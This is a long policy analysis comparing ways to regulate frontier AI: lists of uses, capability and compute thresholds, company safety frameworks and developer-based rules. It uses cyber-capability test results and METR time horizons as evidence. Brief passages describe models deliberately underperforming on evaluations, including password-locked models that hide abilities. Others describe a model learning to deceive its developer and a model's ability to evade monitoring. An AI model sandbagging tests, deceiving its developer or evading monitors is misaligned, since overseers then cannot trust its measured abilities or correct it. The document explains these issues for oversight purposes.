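Most capability thresholds appear in safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks it compared in 2025. Eight of the 12 gave conditions for halting development. The frameworks are partly voluntary, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of it.

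### One threshold from harm to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a threshold for cyberattacks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI first limits its framework to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A wave of cyberattacks could plausibly do that much damage.

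OpenAI then describes two levels of ability that would make such harm more likely. A model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

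The next step is to pick tests. The framework contains very little about them, as the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, so outsiders have to look in the reports OpenAI publishes with its models. In one test, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts.

Someone must then decide whether the results reach the threshold. OpenAI's written threshold contains no test score, so the company has to weigh the results together with expert opinion. In August 2026, after several days of tests, it decided that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the decision the next day. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard because doubt about the tests counts towards crossing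 the threshold.

Finally, the threshold needs safeguards. A High cyber rating requires OpenAI to protect the model from theft, prevent misuse by outside customers and guard against misaligned behaviour when its staff use it widely. The 2025 framework specified no safeguards for a Critical rating and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had some. Unless OpenAI specified them in the following 16 months, it had to work out Astra's safeguards after building the model.

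### The lists inside the frameworks

A capability threshold can cover a misuse that nobody foresaw if the misuse depends on an ability the developer tests for. But developers can only test for abilities they have thought of, so every framework contains a list of risk domains. These lists are much shorter than the AI Act's lists of uses, and they change for similar reasons.

OpenAI's current list has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also included persuasion until April 2025, when *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved it outside the framework. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of misuse. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a category is that the harm would be sudden or irreversible. Propaganda usually works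 slowly, which may explain the decision.

The same revision created five "Research Categories" for dangers that OpenAI studies but that don't yet trigger safeguards. They include nuclear and radiological risks and a model's ability to underperform on purpose. The categories resemble the uses that the European Commission marked for monitoring after its first review of the AI Act. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that these were OpenAI's first changes to the framework since its launch in December 2023.

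Five months later, Google DeepMind took the opposite view of the same danger and added harmful manipulation to its list. Its new threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. Early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this approach with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for external review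 of those reports.

The February rewrite also removed cyberattacks as a category. The previous version had described the dangerous ability but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still tests for this ability, but its policy does not commit it to act on the results. In April 2026, with no cyber threshold in the policy, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model did better on the simulated company network than any other model in their comparison.

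The European Union has tried to set a common minimum. Companies can use its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signatories must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. All four schemes in the table below cover biological weapons, but they differ on two other dangers.

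| Scheme | Cyberattacks | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tracked | Removed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Tracked | Added |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Removed | No threshold |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Specified risk | Specified risk |

A company that signed the Code, as OpenAI did, has to assess manipulation for the EU even though its own framework leaves it out.

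Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They have to consider dangers to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using what they know about their own model and similar ones. This duty is a little like a catch-all clause in export control, because it covers dangers that nobody has listed. But an export control official can write to a company about a suspicious buyer, whereas under the Code the company normally does the searching itself and has a commercial reason to find few risks.

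Companies can change their own lists very quickly because they don't need governments to agree or a parliament to vote. This avoids most of the decision lag that slowed the export-control regimes, but it also makes entries easy to remove. Nobody outside OpenAI could block or delay its removal of persuasion from its list, whereas a single Wassenaar member can keep an outdated entry in place for years.

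### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, with reasons, for each company on each criterion.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion.

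| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall peer ceiling is three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying commitments a competitor has already made. Even the imaginary company would score lowest on analysing risks, probably because nobody has good methods for it yet.

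Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. They concentrated on familiar domains, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and described no process for noticing new ones. Their frameworks can therefore miss new risks, as a list of AI uses can.

The researchers also found that wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often accompanied the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a threshold refers to "severe" harm without defining it, the company can decide later that a particular harm was not severe.

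The six researchers who produced these scores all worked at SaferAI at the time, and one of them had led the earlier work that produced the risk-management model behind the criteria. They scored written commitments, so a careless company with a long document might score higher than a careful one with a short document. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score of 34% applies to a document no longer in force.

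### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what a model can do. A model could therefore cross one and not the other, even if both companies tested it in exactly the same way. Anterola and colleagues proposed converting such thresholds into a common unit, the extra harm that a model would cause each year. For each kind of attack:

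expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt a type of attack 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. If its developer lets only vetted customers use it, and this cuts criminals' effective access to a tenth, the model adds about $25 million.

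The last step matters because whether a model is tolerable can depend on who can use it. Publishing the weights can be riskier than offering the model to everyone online, because users who have the weights can remove its safeguards.

The researchers based their estimate on cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year without AI. They compared the harm that a model like Mythos Preview could add with the $1 billion damage figure in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. To keep the added harm below that figure, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be if anyone could use the model online. This implies unrestricted access would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

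This figure is very uncertain. The estimate for existing losses has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the researchers chose many of the other values themselves as illustrations. At the low end of that range, the model would still add roughly $13 billion in losses, so the uncertainty about existing losses doesn't change the conclusion that unrestricted access would add more than $1 billion. But California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, and thousands of smaller thefts could add up to $67 billion without any one of them reaching it.

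The researchers therefore didn't base their proposed threshold on the dollar figures. The threshold's lowest level requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole attack on the simulated network using at most 100 million tokens. None of the earlier models they listed had done this, including Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, which failed in all ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

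One lucky run would still trigger the safeguards under their rule, which requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. The rule is meant to prevent this, but with the method they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25%.

A test can also miss a capability that a model has. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of failing all ten attempts. Ten attempts would almost always catch a model like Mythos Preview, but a threshold meant to catch the first dangerous model needs many more.

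The method did not produce a threshold for biological weapons because the researchers concluded that the public evidence was too limited to support a number. That result is useful because it shows what a regulator would have to find out first. For AI that automates AI research, they dropped expected harm and proposed watching for a break in the trend of AI progress. Such a break is measurable, but it would appear only after progress had already sped up, so this threshold would give less warning than the others.

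### What tests can miss

Tests become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Scores then levelled off near 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, had reached about 93% by July 2026. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the test can't distinguish a model that is good at exercises from one that could attack a real company.

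When models reach the top of a test, it can no longer distinguish between them. This matters less for a threshold than for a ranking, because a regulator doesn't need to know which of two models is better if both have clearly passed the danger level. The problem arises when models reach the top of the test before experts believe that the danger is real. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the company then has more reason to add safeguards, because the test no longer provides evidence that its model is safe, whereas a standard that demands proof of danger allows the company to carry on as before.

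Results also depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. On the simulated network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at 100 million tokens may therefore succeed for an attacker willing to pay for a billion. Anterola and colleagues would fix the budget in the rule, which makes models comparable but doesn't show what an attacker with a larger budget could do. A developer that wants to rule out an ability should therefore also test at larger budgets and check whether success is still rising.

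The choice of tasks and tools can matter just as much. CyberGym is a collection of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. GPT-5.5 solved 81.8% of the tasks in OpenAI's internal version, which uses only some of them. The best published result on the full set, from an earlier study, was about 20%. Better models explain part of the gap, but outsiders cannot tell how much comes from OpenAI's choice of tasks and setup.

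A model may also score below its true ability because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers have trained models to fail questions on dangerous subjects unless the prompt contains a secret password, which shows that an ordinary test can miss an ability the model has. In those experiments, a little further training on correct answers often brought the ability back. Developers can use the same method to check for hidden abilities, though it may work less well on a model that underperforms deliberately without having been trained to. The Code of Practice requires signatories to try to minimise the risk of such underperformance during evaluations.

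The company whose product is at stake makes most of these choices. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors, and that the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking any promise.

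Outside testing helps with part of this. The UK's AI Security Institute has run the simulated network attack on several companies' models, and the Code of Practice generally requires independent evaluators, with some exceptions. But measuring a model's abilities doesn't show whether its safeguards work against real criminals. That requires records such as how often the company accepts customers with false identities or how often users get around its monitoring.

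Current law gives companies little reason to write precise thresholds. California punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks but sets no capability level that all of them must respect. A company that promises to stop at a particular test score takes a legal risk that a company with vaguer wording avoids.

### One number for every developer

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a much simpler measure. He argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards.

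A language model predicts text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit text that the model did not see in training. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If that probability falls to one quarter, the perplexity rises to 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

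Researchers often quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI published figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. These figures must be logarithms, because perplexity can't go below 1.

Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models' behaviour well enough and had better tools to monitor it. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, also called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step.

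Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, because a model that predicts text better gets a better score even if it took little computation to train.

That second advantage is larger than it first appears. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. This puts them below the compute thresholds in California and New York. The disclosure also suggests the press estimate of roughly 10^27 operations for leading models is too high for many of them.

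Perplexity also requires no list of risk domains, because it tracks general progress instead of a particular danger. For the same reason, a perplexity score doesn't show which dangers a model poses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If nobody can predict this for the next model either, companies would have to guess where to set the limit or use capability tests to decide.

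Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's answer on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The most serious limitation is that loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage when the model practises tasks such as mathematics and coding and is rewarded for success. Kaplan's examples were four OpenAI models, scored on a measure of overall capability that Anthropic uses.

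| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Higher (worse) than GPT-4.5 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because nearly all of the progress in between came after pretraining. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss, the agreement would still have allowed them to release GPT-5.2.

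Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* fits a line that predicts capability from perplexity and release date, using 19 reasoning models with published weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A limit that stopped improvements in perplexity would therefore slow progress by about half at most.

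Ivanov warned that the result may not hold for the leading companies' closed models. Halving the pace of progress would be a substantial effect for a rule that sets a single number, but companies would put more effort into the stages the limit didn't cover, so progress might slow by less than half.

Kaplan's second objection was that a company could make its score worse without making its model weaker. In Ivanov's absurd but clear example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. A subtler change to training might raise perplexity just enough to stay within a limit, and outsiders would struggle to prove that this was the purpose.

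Honest scores are also hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data. Ivanov dealt with this by running every model on the same recent texts and adjusting for how each one splits text into tokens. Scores on web pages, code and other material agreed closely. An independent tester could do the same for closed models, but would need access to versions that companies normally keep private.

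The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone will lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behavior. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make models less safe while slowing their development.

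Kaplan proposed keeping loss as a measure but also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. All three require tests, which take effort, depend on how they are set up and can miss hidden abilities. But a company that wanted to stay under every limit would have to distort several measurements, which is much harder than distorting one.

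## Lists and thresholds compared on hard cases

A threshold applies to a model before anyone has decided how it will be used, while a list of uses applies only once somebody builds, sells or runs a system for a named purpose. Supporters of each approach often think the other regulates the wrong thing, partly because the two groups worry about different dangers.

### The argument for listing uses

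The argument for lists has four premises:

1. The harm an AI system does depends on what people use it for.
2. Legislators can name the dangerous uses in advance.
3. Naming a use tells companies whether the law applies to them.
4. Legislators can amend the list before a new use does much damage.

EU legislators relied on this argument for most of the AI Act. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who wants regulators to concentrate on uses in areas such as health care and criminal justice. The entrepreneur Jean-François Gagné told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he also preferred rules based on use cases, partly because developers can get around rules based on size by using more computation while a model is running (transcript on openparliament.ca).

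Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, accepts the first premise but sees little need for a new list. Laws against fraud and discrimination make no exception for AI, so prosecutors mostly need training and money to enforce them. Perault compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes people who hit someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers.

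The comparison works well for a deepfake app but less well for dangers that arise before anyone uses the model, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out. A model might learn during training to deceive its developer, and its eventual users would have little chance of noticing. A list can help with internal use by naming activities inside the company, such as letting a model design its successor. But listing uses would not prevent the damage done by a spy who steals a training method from a badly guarded laboratory.

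Jeremie Harris argued at the same Canadian hearing that nobody can name the dangerous uses in advance. People will use a system like ChatGPT in too many ways to count, Harris said, so regulating it use by use is a "losing game of whac-a-mole" (transcript on openparliament.ca). But legislators need to name only the dangerous uses, and they can word an entry so that it still applies when the tools change. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, an American health privacy law that predates the widespread use of algorithms in health care and still governs how they handle patient data.

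HIPAA has lasted because it protects a kind of information held by certain organisations, mainly health providers and insurers. For the same reason, it generally doesn't protect what people tell a companion app. Durable wording helps much more when people use a new tool for an old activity than when the activity is new.

Legal certainty also depends on the wording. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs and many services. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a social media algorithm decides who sees a job advertisement, so an employer might have needed an impact assessment to post one. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Ball endorses economist Samuel Hammond's warning that regulation based only on use often reaches much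 further than its supporters expect.

The AI Act deliberately lists systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, because an algorithm that shows engineering jobs only to men can do real harm. Poor drafting therefore doesn't fully explain the absurd results under HB 1709. The Act avoids much of that absurdity by putting most of the duties on the company that supplies the system. So a list can give reasonable certainty, but only if it also makes clear who has to do what.

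The last premise, that legislators can amend the list in time, is the weakest. The EU needed a scandal and a convenient bill to ban sexual deepfake systems within 11 months. Perault's reliance on existing law is the best reply, since a fraudster who uses AI before the list is amended is still committing fraud. This reply is less convincing for a companion chatbot that makes a lonely adult dependent on it, because that may not break any law.

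### The argument for thresholds

The argument for thresholds also has four premises:

1. The danger of a general-purpose model depends on what it can do.
2. Developers or officials can measure its abilities before release.
3. A threshold stays valid when people find new uses.
4. Authorities can act when a model crosses it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) called for strong oversight of the most advanced systems. Harris also wanted rules for models, at least for the most extreme risks. State senator Scott Wiener proposed a compute threshold in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI* (2025), defend thresholds because they help keep regulation narrow and proportionate.

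A model's abilities are only part of its danger, however. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with two models: a highly capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Testing each model separately might reveal nothing alarming, but together the two could be dangerous. The natural response is to test whole systems, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, already refers to a "tool-augmented model". Such tests are more realistic, but somebody still has to choose which tools and models to combine.

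According to an article in *Fortune* (2026), it is practically impossible to test a system in advance with every tool and in every context. The tool that makes a system dangerous may not exist yet when the system is tested. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) notes that capabilities generally can't be measured until after training, so a capability threshold is poorly suited to regulating development. And if the law applies only to models with a known dangerous ability, a company has a reason not to look for one.

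Regulators can address much of this by making tests compulsory, treating a model as over the threshold when tests leave doubt, and requiring new tests after release. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have government examiners test models and check that developers had done their own evaluations. This approach should work fairly well for a model on the developer's servers. If the developer has published the weights, a worrying result six months after release comes too late, because nobody can recall the copies.

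Thresholds handle new uses of a known ability better than lists do. One threshold for hacking covers ransomware, espionage and sabotage, which a list might have to name separately. But LawAI concedes that fixed numbers are particularly likely to become obsolete. A capability threshold also covers only the abilities that somebody thought to include. ARI would therefore let the regulator add risk domains to the five in its proposal but never remove one. This would prevent the kind of deletion that OpenAI and Anthropic made on their own, but the regulator would have to keep any domain that turned out not to matter.

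An early version of SB 1047 tried to keep its compute threshold from going out of date. Besides models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024, so that it would not miss more efficient models. But according to Bullock and colleagues, the most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. Developers would have had to compare their models with one that nobody had built. Legislators later dropped this clause and added a condition that training must cost more than $100 million, to avoid covering cheaper models.

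ARI complains that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments. ARI also reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, American officials can stop a release, but developers don't know what would lead them to do so.

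ARI proposes an emergency power that would let a senior official immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but such evidence may be hard to collect for a danger that has never occurred.

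### When a rule is worth writing in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) analysed a closely related choice. He argued that a rule usually costs more to create, because officials must work out in advance what the law should require, while a standard usually costs more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. Rules therefore tend to be cheaper when many people face the same question.

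The figures below are invented. They compare a detailed rule for an AI system with a duty to take "reasonable care".

| Cost | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | €2,000,000 | €200,000 |
| Legal advice for each company | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| Each court case | €20,000 | €100,000 |
| Expected cost per company, if 1% end up in court | €1,200 | €6,000 |

The rule costs €1.8 million more to write than the standard but saves €4,800 per company, so it recovers that cost once 375 companies have used it. If 10,000 companies sell or use hiring software, the rule costs €14 million in total and the standard costs €60.2 million. If only 20 companies develop frontier models, the rule costs about €2 million and the standard costs €320,000.

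Those 375 companies also have to face the question before the rule's wording goes out of date. That requires 75 new companies a year if the wording lasts five years, but all 375 in a single year if it lasts only one.

On these numbers, hiring software should have a rule and frontier models a standard. But the calculation leaves out the harm the law is meant to prevent. If a rule for the 20 developers cut the chance of a €1 billion accident by only 0.2 percentage points, that would be worth €2 million, more than the standard saves. A rule might have this effect because, as Kaplow also argues, people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act.

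That favours a rule only if officials know what to put in it. A rule that required the wrong safety test could make 20 developers do useless work. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators of frontier AI start with broad principles and close supervision, then move towards specific rules as they learn more. Close supervision is important because a court that applies a standard after a catastrophe can only award damages.

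Kaplow also separates *when* officials decide what the law requires from how detailed the law is. The AI Act's lists and its compute threshold are both mainly rules written in advance, although the threshold is much simpler. A capability threshold that refers to "severe harm" is closer to a standard. Choosing between lists and thresholds is therefore not the same as choosing between rules and standards.

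### Five cases

The table checks five imaginary products against the AI Act's lists, its compute threshold of 10^25 operations, and capability thresholds like those in company frameworks. The deepfake app and the hiring filter use small models. A start-up built the companion chatbot on another company's large model. Training the distilled model took about 2 × 10^24 operations, including those used to generate its synthetic data. The agent runs on a very large model and can attack computer systems after its developer gives it new tools.

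| Case | List of uses | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap sexual-deepfake app | Banned since 2 December 2026 | Missed | Missed, because it needs no tracked ability |
| Hiring filter | Covered, with duties from December 2027 | Missed | Missed, for the same reason |
| Companion chatbot | Mostly missed, unless it manipulates users or recognises emotions | Covers the large model but not the start-up's product | Covered only if manipulation is a tracked ability and the model reaches the threshold |
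| Small distilled model | Covered only in a listed use | Missed, unless the Commission designates it | Covered if someone bound by the threshold tests it |
| Agent that learns to hack | Missed, because no entry names hacking | Covered from the start | Covered once someone tests it with the new tools |

The list works best where an ordinary ability harms particular people, but its record is weaker than the table suggests. Until December 2026, no duty in force under the AI Act's lists addressed the main danger of either the deepfake app or the hiring filter.

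The agent that can break into computers is the strongest case for using thresholds. Its developer can't list every reason someone might break into a computer, and the attacks are already crimes, so another prohibition would add little. The public needs someone to notice the ability and restrict access in time. The two thresholds are more useful together, because the compute threshold gives the developer duties before the ability appears and the capability threshold shows when stronger safeguards are necessary.

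Neither lists nor thresholds handle the companion chatbot well. Its harm may come from months of conversation with a vulnerable person, which takes no unusual skill at persuasion, so a capability threshold could miss it. A list entry for "systems intended as companions" would cover the start-up but miss a general chatbot that people use in the same way. Legislators could follow the deepfake ban and cover products that foreseeably become companions, unless the provider has adequate safeguards.

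The distilled model is hard to find because its developer may have no duty to test it. A company's framework doesn't bind an outsider who copied its model's abilities.

### Using both, or regulating the developer

The obvious compromise is to use a threshold for models and a list for uses, as the AI Act already does. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that the debate treats AI as a single object, when it is a system of layers and different interventions work very differently on each. The cases support this. A combination would cover the deepfake app, the hiring filter and the agent, but it would still miss much of what worries people about companions and distilled models.

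A combined law would also divide responsibility. If a start-up builds a chatbot on another company's model and the chatbot harms a user, each company can blame the part the other built. The law therefore has to specify what information the model's developer must give the start-up and which of them must fix the problem.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose focusing regulation on the largest developers and giving rules for models and uses a smaller role. Both describe their ideas as exploratory, and Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.

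Their sample law would cover any company that had spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year or planned to do so in the current one. They thought five to ten American companies were developing frontier systems. Caputo (2025) helps explain the appeal of a spending trigger. When abilities came mostly from enormous training runs, regulators could find the important companies by tracking the resources those runs needed, but Caputo sees increasing evidence that this period is ending. A spending trigger identifies the same companies directly instead of through their training runs.

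One argument for regulating whole AI companies is that they resemble banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory doesn't normally become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. An AI company can likewise make a safe product risky if it stops checking its staff or guards its research badly. Rules for the whole company could cover these failures, as well as models that it uses only internally.

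This approach also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and give them tools, so a duty to report each new model invites argument about which ones count as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything it is training, storing or running, and separately before any decision likely to increase its systems' abilities substantially. The developer of the agent would have to report its plan to add powerful tools, whether or not it called the result a new model.

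Of the other cases, a developer-based law would miss the deepfake app, the hiring filter and the start-up's companion. It would cover the distilled model only if a large developer had made it. Ball and Ramakrishnan intend their proposal for frontier risks and leave systems for narrow tasks, such as processing insurance claims, to other rules.

The dollar figure could also go out of date as spending on AI grows. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They also think legislators can follow company spending more easily than training methods. Their expectation seems likely to hold, but someone still needs the power to update a spending threshold.

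A company might try to stay below the limit by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Regulators could treat the subsidiaries as one company, as banking regulators already do with companies under common control. An attempt would also be easy to notice because so few companies can work at the frontier.

Lawmakers can also combine spending and compute thresholds, and coverage depends heavily on whether a developer must meet both or either one. ARI would cover only developers that have both started or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company that made a dangerous distilled model for $5 million would meet neither threshold. If meeting either one were enough, the law would cover high-spending companies whose models take little compute to train, but it would still miss this company.

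Ball and Ramakrishnan think such cheap, dangerous models are perhaps the more worrying objection to their proposal, and admit they have no very good answer. If only a few companies made these models, a second developer-based law might work, but they doubt the number would stay small. Strict limits on who may possess the models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between governments. They would therefore spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models, whose developers would still need regulating.

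## How fast each approach needs institutions to act

Lists, thresholds and rules for developers all fail if institutions act too late. Officials may need to draft a new list entry or test a model before its release, and somebody has to notice a cheap model that no rule covers. How long institutions have to act depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly people find harmful uses for it. Of these two, only the pace of improvement has been measured well.

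### How quickly AI improves

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled professionals take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

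The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Recent models have probably improved faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. It also reports that METR's update of 20 November found some abilities still growing exponentially.

These figures show how much changes during a legal delay. If the delay lasts L months and the doubling time is d months:

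growth during the delay = 2^(L/d)

New Wassenaar controls have taken 14 to 30 months to reach American exporters, so a 17-month delay is not unusual. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about fivefold if it doubles every seven months and about 19-fold if it doubles every four.

The doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and it changed by less than 10% in every version. With a doubling time between 3.6 and 4.4 months, time horizons grow 15- to 26-fold over 17 months. The horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error in the estimates of how long people need could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

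The trend could also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic in which METR estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through a 17-month delay, task length would grow 83-fold instead of 19-fold.

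Even specialists struggle to forecast AI capabilities a year ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest time horizon to rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Legislators who write a number into a bill have to guess further ahead, usually with less expertise.

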